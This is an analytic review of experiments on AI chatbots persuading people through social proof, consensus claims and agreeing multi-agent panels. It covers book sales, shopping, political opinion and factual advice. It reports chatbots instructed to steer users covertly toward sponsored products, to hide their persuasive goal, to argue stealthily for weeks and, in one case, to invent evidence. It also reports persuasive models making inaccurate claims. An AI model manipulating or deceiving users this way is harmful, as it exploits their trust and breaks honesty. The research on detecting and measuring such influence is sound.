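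Social proof also falls under several of the categories. "Readers report being deeply moved" counts as an unverifiable claim of acclaim, because nothing in the catalogue confirms it. "Thousands of readers agree", about a book with 12 reviews, counts as fabrication. "Some readers found the pacing slow" counts as a warning. All three are claims about what other readers thought, and warnings were the category that best predicted what people chose. Some of the apparent effect of warnings may therefore come from negative social proof. Salvi and colleagues don't report how many warnings cited other readers.

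Readers could probably see the books' real ratings as well. The researchers told the models that "book details and metadata" would appear on the screen automatically, and the catalogue held each book's average rating and number of ratings. If those figures were on display, a model that praised a 4.2 rating was mostly repeating what the reader already knew, so the repetition should have had little informational influence. The coefficient would then measure the effect of mentioning popularity to readers who could already see it, and readers who had seen no ratings might have responded more.

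Errors in the labels could also hide an effect, because random errors tend to pull a coefficient towards zero. Three AI models labelled the conversations, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. Their labels matched those of two human coders well on a test set of 75 descriptions, but the published agreement figures imply that the humans agreed on only three cases of social proof in that set.

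The concealed version provides somewhat better evidence about the other strategies, because the researchers changed the model's instructions for it. When told to be subtle and keep the descriptions similar in length, the models almost stopped giving rivals flat descriptions (the gap fell from 42 points to 8), personalised about half as much and issued fewer warnings. The share of readers choosing a sponsored book fell by 20.5 points, or 8.8 points after adjusting for the eleven strategies. This makes it more believable that the treatment of rivals mattered, but the instructions changed several things together and didn't single out social proof.

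### Steering and spending in other experiments

An earlier, simpler experiment also found that a chatbot can steer shoppers. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), people talked to an assistant that ran on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical choice between two products. The assistant, which was instructed not to lie, subtly favoured one product for some people and the other for the rest. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product, and people rated the favoured product 19% more attractive.

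The 36-point gap is at least 0.9 SD, but it is between people whom the assistant pushed in opposite directions. If both pushes were equally strong, each had an effect of a little under 0.5 SD, about half the effect of persuasion in the book experiment. Far more people noticed the favouritism than in the book experiment (61% against 22%), perhaps because it is easier to spot with only two products. The effect was weaker among those who noticed, but still significant.

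Werner and colleagues use an invented sales conversation to illustrate what such assistants can do, and it includes the line "Many customers buy both". But their experiment, like the book experiment, tested the whole conversation, and they didn't vary the social proof in it.

Two experiments with real spending suggest that the overall effect of a shopping chatbot can be much smaller. Zac and Gal, writing for the website ProMarket, describe giving 265 people 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep the change. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search. The increase was largest, averaging just over a euro, when the chatbot had instructions to steer them towards expensive items. The clothes they bought had no better user ratings.

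According to Zac and Gal, Amazon's own search tends to put bestsellers first, while the chatbots drew attention to established brands. A shopper who switches from a search page to a chatbot may therefore see less evidence of what other customers bought. The evidence that remains may also be more positive. TUN's news report *Chatbot Bias Can Sway What You Buy, UC San Diego Study Finds* describes an experiment in which people were 32% more likely to say they would buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a customer review than after reading the review itself.

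*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the largest trial, in which a company tested its own sales chatbot, Javo. In the trial, which had 14.8 million visitors, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% across the shops and booking sites. If 2% of visitors normally bought something and the whole gain came from extra buyers, the share would rise to 2.2%, an effect of only 0.04 SD. The difference from the book experiment is probably mostly because Javo had to persuade people to spend money at all, while Salvi and colleagues' readers had to choose a book and the chatbot only influenced which one. Javo's average also included visitors who never opened the chat.

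### Experiments that randomise the popularity cue

A direct test would show a claim about popularity to some shoppers, chosen at random, and keep everything else the same. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) comes close to this, but its shoppers are language models, so it doesn't measure how people respond. It adds a single sentence to a product description, ranging from "A popular choice" to a claim that over 100,000 customers have chosen the product.

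Toni (2025), in *AI Nudges in E-Commerce*, had 220 people look for a birthday present costing up to $50 in a mock online shop. Some had no chatbot, some had a neutral one, and others had a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used social proof, scarcity, personalisation or changing prices. The main outcome was impulsive buying, which Toni defined as putting an item in the basket within 60 seconds. The rate was 18% with social proof and 33% with scarcity.

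If the six groups were equal in size, each had about 37 people, so those rates amount to roughly 7 and 12 shoppers. A difference of five people could easily be due to chance. Toni also gave participants sample questions, including "What's a popular gift right now?" Anyone who asked the neutral chatbot that question was asking for social proof, which would have made the comparison less clear. And a shopper who decided quickly might have made the same purchase anyway.

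The best of these tests used written recommendations instead of a conversation. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, asked 529 people to choose an instant coffee or a hotel from options that already matched their stated preferences. A language model explained each recommendation in one of four ways: by mentioning only the person's preferences, adding plain facts about sustainability, framing those facts more persuasively, or combining them with a statement about what other people do (a descriptive norm).

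Plain facts left choices essentially unchanged. When the explanation included the norm, 67% of people chose a sustainable option, significantly more than when it mentioned only preferences. With the persuasive framing, 69% did. The plain version contained the same facts about sustainability, so the increase is hard to attribute to the facts themselves. Because people were randomly assigned to read about others' behaviour, this is better evidence than the regression on book conversations, which had the opposite result.

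The effect may also have been considerable. If the four groups were equal in size and each person chose once, a gap of about 12 points, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, would have been needed for significance in a simple comparison. But as with the first hotel towel experiment, a significant result from groups of this size may overstate the true effect. The norm also did no better than the framing, so telling people what others chose may be one of several wordings that work about equally well. A model can use many of these wordings in one conversation, so adding social proof there could make less difference than it did here.

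## Chatbots that argue politics and the strategies that move opinions

No one controlled when the models that sold books mentioned other readers, so the effect of those remarks couldn't be separated from that of the rest of the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a better test on political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They assigned the model's strategy at random, and one strategy was to appeal to what other people think.

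### Eight strategies assigned at random

In three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, British adults chatted online with an AI model about a political position, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public spaces. The studies covered 707 positions and 19 models, from very small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were then among the most advanced. The paper's figure of 76,977 participants is a count of responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part in more than one study.

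Before and after the chat, participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 on three questions: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The effect of a conversation is the difference between their final opinions and those of a control group that chatted about subjects such as dogs and homework. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average their chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

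Every model received the same basic task, which was to win support for the position without telling the user that this was its goal. The researchers then added one of eight instructions. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The others told it to:

- present facts and evidence
- draw out the user's views before arguing (deep canvassing, a technique from doorstep campaigns)
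- tell stories about individuals
- tie the policy to the user's moral values (moral reframing)
- argue like a professional debater
- appeal to social norms
- mix any of these strategies as it saw fit

Under the norms prompt, the model had to act as a canvasser "who specializes in highlighting social consensus and community trends". It had to establish that it and the user belonged to the same community and give examples of how others there "might view this issue". It also had to provide "concrete statistics about local support" where possible, cite endorsements from respected figures, and emphasize growing momentum. The prompt therefore combined several forms of social proof with some appeals to authority. About 10,000 conversations used the norms prompt and another 10,000 used the basic one, making this test far larger than any of the shopping experiments.

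### The result for social norms

| Strategy | Effect compared with the basic prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 points | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Mixture of all strategies | +1.37 points | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Debate | +1.26 points | 0.81 to 1.71 |
| Norms | +0.04 points | −0.41 to 0.49 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 points | −0.47 to 0.43 |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 points | −1.23 to −0.33 |
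| Deep canvassing | −1.53 points | −1.96 to −1.10 |

The intervals for the last five strategies come from the published standard errors. Compared with the control group, conversations with the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points and those with the information prompt by 10.60 points. The norms prompt therefore moved opinions by about 8.4 points, a large change but almost the same as the models achieved without any particular strategy.

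The estimate is also precise. If opinions on these issues have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the upper end of the interval for norms is less than 0.02 standard deviations. Telling a chatbot to argue from consensus is therefore at most very slightly more persuasive than letting it choose its own strategy.

The average combines four sets of conversations with somewhat different results:

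| Conversations | Checkable claims per conversation, basic and norms | Norms compared with basic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, many models | 2.4 and 4.1 | +0.54 points | −0.36 to 1.45 |
| First study, GPT-4o only | 1.6 and 3.3 | +0.21 points | −0.57 to 0.98 |
| Second study, mostly Llama models | 3.4 and 6.1 | +0.32 points | −0.71 to 1.34 |
| Third study, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 | 4.3 and 12.0 | −0.91 points | −1.82 to 0.00 |

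In the third study, which used only advanced models, the norms prompt did slightly worse than the basic one. The difference is barely statistically significant and is one of 28 such comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. But deep canvassing and moral reframing also had their worst results in the third study, at −3.47 and −1.82 points. An advanced model probably argues well without a prescribed strategy, in which case restricting it to a single psychological technique would reduce its persuasiveness more than it does a weaker model's.

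Hackenburg and colleagues stress that their results apply to these strategies when language models use them. A chatbot that tries to "establish shared community membership" doesn't belong to the community, unlike a neighbour who says that the whole street supports a cycle lane, and users may have found the attempt odd.

### Claims about policies and claims about people

The researchers attribute the ranking to information density, the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the transcripts. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87).

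Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. In the third study, models made an average of 21.8 claims with the information prompt, compared with 4.3 with the basic prompt and about 2 with moral reframing or deep canvassing. The correlation between claims and persuasion across strategies was 0.77, but its interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight strategies. The researchers also randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence can also change an argument's tone and structure.

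Another experiment supports their explanation. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes chatbots that argued for candidates during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. The chatbots' persuasive effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence.

The norms prompt is an exception to the pattern, because it led models to make roughly two to three times as many checkable claims as the basic prompt without making them more persuasive. In the third study, conversations with the norms, debate and mixed prompts contained nearly the same number of claims (12.0, 12.8 and 12.4). But the debate prompt was 1.16 points more persuasive than the basic prompt and the mixed prompt was 1.87 points more persuasive, while the norms prompt was 0.91 points less persuasive. The norms prompt was also less persuasive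 than the debate and mixed prompts in each of the other three sets of conversations.

One likely reason is that many of the claims under the norms prompt were about what people think, and a policy's popularity is only indirect evidence of its merits. The invented claims "62% of people in Leeds support a sugar tax" and "a similar tax cut sales of sugary drinks by a fifth" would each count as one checkable claim. The counts don't separate claims about public support from claims about a policy's effects, so this explanation is an inference.

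Social proof could still be useful within a broader argument. The information prompt, the most successful, told models to cite "specific studies and expert opinions", so its conversations may have included claims about expert agreement. The debate prompt listed public opinion among thirteen kinds of argument, and the mixed prompt contained the full instructions for norms. Both did better than the basic prompt, though the experiment can't show whether the appeals to other people helped.

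Personalisation had little effect on political opinions. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 points on average. In the book conversations, however, personalisation was among the three strategies that clearly predicted that a user would choose a sponsored book. The difference makes sense if personalising a sales pitch mostly means matching a book to the reader's taste. In a political argument, knowing that a user is 45 and votes Labour doesn't give the model any new evidence about a tax.

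### More claims, less accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and 81% of claims scored above 50. The information prompt made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the third study, the figures were 72% and 82%.

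A statistical model predicted which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on their combination of AI model, prompt and training. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

The false claims may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one large Llama model to invent evidence, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, a statistically insignificant difference. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. Falsehood probably matters more when the position itself is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models to be accurate made them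 much worse at promoting conspiracy theories.

Accuracy is a particular problem for claims about majorities. The norms prompt asked for local statistics, but there were probably no polls in the user's own town on most of the 707 positions. The models also had to defend whichever position they were assigned, such as abolishing Britain's top rate of income tax, even if most people opposed it.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. By that definition, quoting a real poll and naming its source is persuasion, while inventing a majority is manipulation. Some cases fall in between, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", according to a warning quoted in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in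 either direction* (2026). For example, a chatbot might cite a poll in which 70% supported a tax and leave out another in which support fell to 45% once the question mentioned the cost.

### A norms prompt and a single consensus claim

The 0.04-point difference reflects both a greater emphasis on social proof and the loss of whatever that emphasis displaced. It does not isolate the effect of telling someone that most people agree, because the study compared complete conversations, and a model with the basic prompt could also mention public opinion.

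A simple calculation illustrates the displacement. Suppose that a basic conversation contains no social proof and that its arguments are worth 8.3 points. A conversation with the norms prompt drops a share *s* of those arguments and adds social proof worth *N* points. The difference between the two conversations is then

*N* − 8.3*s*

and the experiment found that this is close to zero. If the model kept all its arguments (*s* = 0), the social proof was worth nothing. If it dropped a quarter of them, the social proof was worth about 2.1 points, and if it dropped half, about 4.2.

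The American poll experiment provides a check on these values. In that experiment, a poll figure 20 points higher raised support for a policy by 2.7 points. An effect of that size would fit the result for norms if the models had dropped about a third of their ordinary arguments. Social proof could therefore change opinions and still give a chatbot no advantage, because it replaced arguments that were equally persuasive.

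The prompt also combined several tactics that an experimenter would want to test separately. One reply might mention a majority, a local doctor's endorsement and a growing movement. If the endorsement helped and the talk of a movement annoyed people, the two effects would partly cancel out. A model could also follow the prompt by using vague phrases like "many people in your area", which are less informative than a poll figure and less likely to surprise anyone.

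The questions after the chat covered the policy and the conversation, including whether it was enjoyable and whether the arguments were strong, but not what participants thought other people believed. So it's unclear whether the norms prompt failed to change perceived norms, or changed them without changing opinions, as the message about climate scientists largely did. In the second case, the prompt might still have affected what people did, as in the Saudi experiment.

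### One month later

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their first study a month later. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained, so a change of nine points would have shrunk to between three and four. PsyPost reports that about a third of the change in the election experiments was still present weeks later.

This is some evidence of private acceptance. A participant who moved the slider only to be agreeable has less reason to give the same answer a month later, though some may have remembered their earlier answer and wanted to be consistent. The figures cover GPT-4o conversations as a whole, so they can't show whether opinions changed by social proof last as long as opinions changed by facts. There is reason to suspect they don't, since a user who remembers a fact about a tax still has a reason to support the tax, while a majority can seem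 less impressive after a few conversations with friends who disagree.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss an assigned political issue. In everyday use, someone may talk to a chatbot for weeks without mentioning politics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up.

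The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Effect on attitudes | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question |
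|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 SD | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 SD | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert influence. Its effect also fits the earlier results well, because the 10.60 points from the information prompt would be about 0.35 SD if opinions have an SD of 30 points.

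The stealth effect may be small because the topic rarely came up. Suppose it came up for only one user in ten, and the chatbot changed that user's opinion as much as an overt conversation would. The average effect across all users would be 0.1 × 0.36, or 0.036 SD, which is almost exactly what Kalla found. If the topic came up for everyone, the same average would mean that the stealthy arguments barely worked. The average alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the difference matters for someone who often discusses politics with a chatbot.

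Opinion changes also had more time to fade in the stealth group. An argument in the second week had six weeks to wear off, while the overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use. If the overt effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues measured, it would be 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month. That would still be about four times the stealth effect, but the gap would be much smaller. Subtlety may also weaken persuasion, since concealed persuasion was only about half as effective as open persuasion in the book experiment.

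By a rough calculation that assumes the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The true effect of stealth persuasion could therefore be zero or perhaps 0.1 SD, but not close to 0.36 SD.

Passing remarks about what most people think should affect the average user even less. Kalla's chatbot argued its case whenever it had the chance, while a remark that most people support a tax might take up half a sentence in an answer about grocery prices. If two months of such argument moves the average opinion by 0.034 SD, an occasional half-sentence is unlikely to do more, at least on an economic policy that people already have a view on.

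But a user who asks about the policy itself, for example by typing "should I support the sugar tax?", will read the answer closely, and even a short answer can be persuasive. In two of the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of having a conversation. Messages from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and those from GPT-4.5 by 6.9 points, about two thirds of the effect of a full conversation. A claim about majority support would be most likely to persuade in an answer to a direct policy question, where the user wants help forming an opinion.

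### From survey experiments to the public

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues raised the same concern about their own results, since it's unclear how many people would sustain a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

The effect on public opinion depends on how many people have such conversations and how persuasive the conversations are. Suppose that 5% of adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that moves them by 10 points, and that 40% of the change lasts for a month. A month later, the average opinion of all adults will have moved by 0.05 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.2 points. Doubling either the chatbot's persuasiveness or the share of adults it reaches would raise this to 0.4 points.

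Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if experimental results carried over to the real world, there should be signs of it by now, and that there are none. AI models now change people's views on policies by about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do, and every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them.

That argument is stronger against large effects than against small ones. A shift of 21 percentage points in support for a policy would be obvious in any opinion poll, but a one-point shift would fall within an ordinary poll's margin of error. Without a control group, nobody could tell whether chatbots had caused the smaller shift.

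## Groups of robots and chatbots that agree with each other

When several chatbots in one conversation hold the same opinion, the user faces a majority directly, much as Asch's students did. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that some organisations already run several chatbots at once on social media. It distinguishes agents that form a majority themselves, by each saying "I think self-driving cars are good", from a chatbot that gives an ordinary message about human norms, such as the claim that half of all people recycle.

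### Robots in Asch's line task

Researchers first studied conformity to groups of machines using robots. In 2014, Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's line experiment with robots instead of human confederates. According to Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Brandstetter's team found no significant conformity when the robots merely stated their answers and interacted little with the participants. In 2018, Vollmer and colleagues found that children went along with a group of robots, while adults tended to resist. Also in 2018, Salomons and colleagues found that people did conform to robots in a version of the task where the right answer wasn't obvious.

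The two motives for conformity can explain most of this. An adult comparing lines can see the right answer and has little reason to want a robot's approval, so the robots have neither informational nor normative influence. Children may care more about what robots think of them, or may assume that machines know best. Either would produce the result Vollmer and colleagues found.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reviews experiments in which people conformed less to robots than to humans on simple perceptual tasks. Robots had more informational influence when the task was uncertain, such as judging someone's emotions, because people then had a reason to consult them. Normative influence, the pressure to fit in, is generally weaker from machines than from people, but a more human appearance or manner can increase it.

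*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites research in which people saw robots as a group only when there were at least three of them, and tended to conform when they trusted the robots.

### The same arguments from one, three or five chatbots

Song and colleagues tested whether the number of agents matters when the arguments stay the same. They randomly assigned about 90 adults (the paper gives both 93 and 94) to talk with one, three or five AI agents. Participants discussed whether to allow self-driving cars on the roads and whether violent video games make young people violent. A single agent made all the scripted arguments, while agents in groups took turns making the same ones. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. All participants knew the agents were AI.

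Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 1 to 6 before and after the conversations. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.509 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one agent moved an average of 0.161 points away from it. The gap of 0.67 points equals 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

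| Number of agents | Shift towards agents who disagreed | Said their opinion changed at least somewhat | Felt pressure to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.161 | 18% | 3% |
| Three | +0.509 | 29% | 12% |
| Five | no significant difference from one | 37% | 20% |

The single agent was surprisingly unpersuasive, given that individual chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study moved opinions by 8 to 10 points out of 100. The arguments in Song and colleagues' study were short and generic, such as that passengers in a self-driving car can relax while it drives. Adding more agents might make less difference when a single chatbot already argues well.

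The effect was also inconsistent. On one of the two topics, the number of agents made no detectable difference (p = 0.916). Five agents changed opinions no more than three did, and apparently less. Song and colleagues suggest that five opponents provoked reactance, which is resistance to persuasion that people experience as a threat to their freedom. But they didn't measure reactance, and with only about 30 people per group, the apparent drop from three agents to five could be due to chance. Sasaki and Inaba mention a similar result from an older experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues, in which adding persuaders left people feeling alienated and persuaded fewer of them.

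Participants' opinions became more extreme when the agents agreed with them, by 0.25 points with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. If having more agents were enough to strengthen people's views, three agents should have had a larger effect than one.

Participants who talked with more agents felt more normative influence. For example, they agreed more strongly that they "had to agree" with the agents. One compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Ratings of informational influence didn't differ significantly between the groups. People also didn't find the opposing arguments more convincing when more agents made them. With one agent, 32% found them convincing, compared with 27% with three and 36% with five.

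Song and colleagues conclude that agreement among the agents created pressure without making their view seem more accurate, perhaps because people assume that all AI agents draw on the same system. This is plausible, but they measured informational influence by asking participants whether the agents' opinion had influenced their decision, and someone who gave in to pressure could also answer yes.

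The agents in a group also praised each other's points, and a host agent sometimes announced that they all agreed. One participant felt like an outsider "for a split second" on hearing this. A lone agent has nobody to agree with, so the experiment measured the combined effect of more voices, their friendliness to each other and the host's announcement. Showing five models' answers in separate columns, with no conversation between them, might have a smaller effect.

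### Panels that give advice on questions of fact

Tsuchiya and Baba studied AI majorities on questions with right answers. They recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, 260 of them for the main experiment. Each person read 50 profiles and made one of three kinds of prediction: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer.

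The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees. A language model explained each tree's prediction in ordinary sentences. The researchers chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 profiles, or 70%. People's own first answers were right 64% of the time, so the advice could improve their accuracy.

Three advisers helped a little more than one on the income and dating tasks. Final accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

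Whether the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people switched to the advisers' answer, or to the majority's answer, after first choosing the opposite.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
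| Five AIs, split 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter among five reduced switching by 14 to 29 percentage points. The reduction was statistically significant for reoffending and dating but not for income. Asch's subjects also resisted the group more when one person disagreed with it, though that effect was larger.

Unanimity led to overreliance, meaning that participants gave up right answers when the advisers were wrong. Participants who started out right kept their answer only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer. When only two of the three were wrong, participants kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. Unanimous panels also helped participants correct their own mistakes. On the income task, those who started out wrong accepted the right answer 90%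 of the time from a unanimous panel and 46% of the time from a divided one.

Tsuchiya and Baba randomized the number of advisers but not whether they agreed. Advisers tend to agree on easier cases, and people may be more willing to change their minds about those. The profiles that divided the panel may have confused everyone. An experimenter could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of the profile's difficulty by showing some people a unanimous panel and others a divided panel for the same profile.

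Tsuchiya and Baba's participants seem to have treated agreement as evidence, which Song and colleagues' participants apparently didn't do. People in every group reported little pressure from the AIs, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Several said they treated the majority as more likely to be right, although others felt they had to go along with it. People who found the AIs more intelligent switched more often in two of the nine groups, and people who felt more pressure switched more often in one. Only these three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so they are weak evidence for either motive.

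In a second experiment with 88 new participants, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the three advisers human faces, names and a conversational style. People noticed the difference but were no more likely to follow the advice. This makes sense if people followed the advisers because they took agreement as evidence, since a human face doesn't make a prediction about someone's income more reliable.

### How much five advisers are worth

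Should five advisers who agree be more convincing than one? Imagine a yes-or-no question, such as whether sugar taxes reduce sugar consumption, on which a user thinks either answer equally likely. Five advisers, each right 70% of the time, all say yes. If they make their mistakes independently, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 0.7/0.3:

(0.7 / 0.3)⁵ ≈ 69

Odds of 69 to 1 correspond to a probability of 69/70, or 98.6%. The user should be almost certain.

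Now suppose the five advisers are copies of one model and always give the same answer. The other four answers are certain to match the first, so they add no information. The odds that the answer is right are 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 to 1, so the user should be 70% confident. The user sees the same five answers in both cases, but the chance of error is 1.4% with independent advisers and 30% with copies.

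When independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time disagree, their opposing answers cancel out. In a 4 to 1 split, one yes cancels the no and three remain, so the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)³, a probability of 92.7%. A 3 to 2 split leaves one yes, which justifies 70% confidence, the same as a single adviser's answer.

On all three tasks, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants followed a 3 to 2 majority of AIs less often than a single AI (30% against 54% on income, for example). They also followed a 2 to 1 majority less often than a single AI, though a one-vote lead should count the same as one AI's advice. The cases that split the panels may have been harder, but people may also be put off by visible disagreement more than they should be. A single AI with a 30% error rate gives no such sign that it could be wrong.

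Real advisers fall between full independence and exact copying. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five took their answer from one shared source and a 90% chance that they judged independently. They will be unanimously right with a probability of

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.221

and unanimously wrong with a probability of

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.032

Unanimous advice is therefore right 87% of the time (0.221/0.253). A small chance of a shared source raises the risk of error from 1.4% to about 13%. Five independent advisers almost never all make the same mistake, so when all five are wrong, the shared source is nearly always the reason.

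Different companies' chatbots are trained on much of the same public text. A user who gets the same answer from three of them should therefore be more confident than after one answer, but less confident than the formula for independent advisers implies. Tsuchiya and Baba's decision trees had a similar problem because they were all trained on the same 500 examples, which reduces the advantage of a panel over a single tree. Independent trees with the same accuracy would have had a correct majority 78% of the time in panels of three and 84% in panels of five.

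The calculation should also include the user's own judgement. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were right 64% of the time before they saw any advice. If such a person says no and five independent advisers say yes, the advisers have a 97.5% chance of being right. If the five are copies of one model, the chance is only 57%, assuming that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Switching is still slightly better than keeping the original answer, so giving up a right answer isn't necessarily foolish, but the person should be much less confident after switching than if the advisers were independent.

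None of this applies directly to whether a sugar tax is fair. Five advisers can't each have a 70% chance of being right about fairness in the way they can about sales of sugary drinks. Agreement among machines should therefore matter more for the facts in a political question than for the values. Lee and Lee tested roughly this idea.

### Unanimous opposition on facts and on values

Lee and Lee had 127 people from Britain and the United States chat with three agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each participant discussed one question of value, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family". Participants recorded their opinions on a scale from −50 to 50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds.

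Some participants faced three agents that all disagreed with them throughout. Others had one agent against them and two on their side. The remaining group also started with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

Lee and Lee report that unanimous opposition shifted people's opinions more than the other arrangements did on factual statements, but not on questions of value. The averages below come from the coefficients of their statistical models and cover all four rounds. Total movement counts shifts in either direction. Net movement measures the shift towards the opposing side, so a negative figure means people became firmer in their original view.

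| Agents | Values, total movement | Values, net movement | Facts, total movement | Facts, net movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opponents | 11 points | 4 points | 31 points | 12 points |
| One opponent, two supporters | 11 points | −2 points | 24 points | 13 points |
| Supporters change sides | 11 points | −5 points | 18 points | 3 points |

On factual statements, three opposing agents produced a net shift of about 12 points towards their side, no more than one opposing agent did when two others supported the person's view. The additional movement when all three disagreed was mostly away from the agents' side, as some people became more certain that they were right. One opponent with a good argument may be enough to persuade someone who was guessing about a factual statement.

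On questions of value, people moved 4 points towards three opposing chatbots and 2 points away from one opponent grouped with two supporters. That difference of 6 or 7 points is in the direction expected from conformity, but Lee and Lee found no reliable differences in net movement between the arrangements on either kind of question. With just over 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The two supporters could also account for some of the difference, since three opponents were not compared with a single chatbot.

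Few people changed sides on questions of value at any point. Among those who faced three opponents, 12% did, compared with 9% in each of the other groups. On factual statements, the figures were 46% with three opponents, 26% with one, and 37% when the supporters changed sides, but even these differences were not statistically significant.

Participants trusted the unanimous agents less than the divided ones and found them less useful. One participant thought the unanimous agents' agreement "looked coordinated or scripted". This reaction might be a sensible response to a group of copies, or participants might just have disliked being contradicted, since everyone who saw the divided agents had two of them on their side.

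The contrast between facts and values fits the results on single chatbots, where claims about a policy's effects seemed to persuade people more than claims about its popularity. It fits less well with Song and colleagues' experiment, in which three agents changed people's opinions on social issues. But whether violent games cause violence and whether self-driving cars are safe are largely factual questions, while a tipping rule depends less on facts.

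### A companion who accepts the argument first

A machine can also provide social proof by playing another member of the audience. Sasaki and Inaba had 480 people in Japan talk to a chatbot that urged them to eat regular or balanced meals. For three quarters of them, an AI companion called Yuu joined the chat, supposedly to hear the same advice. Yuu raised doubts at first, then either accepted the advice in the third of five turns or stayed unconvinced. Everyone who saw Yuu stay unconvinced had first chatted with it about their daily habits, as had some of those who saw it accept the advice.

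This resembles an online shop where a program posing as another customer decides to buy just before the user does. According to the abstract, attitudes changed significantly more when Yuu accepted the advice than when Yuu was unconvinced. The results look different when compared with those of the 120 people who had no companion. The figures are changes on a five-point scale of how often people wanted to eat well.

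| Companion | Attitude change compared with no companion | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded, after a friendly chat | +0.27 | No |
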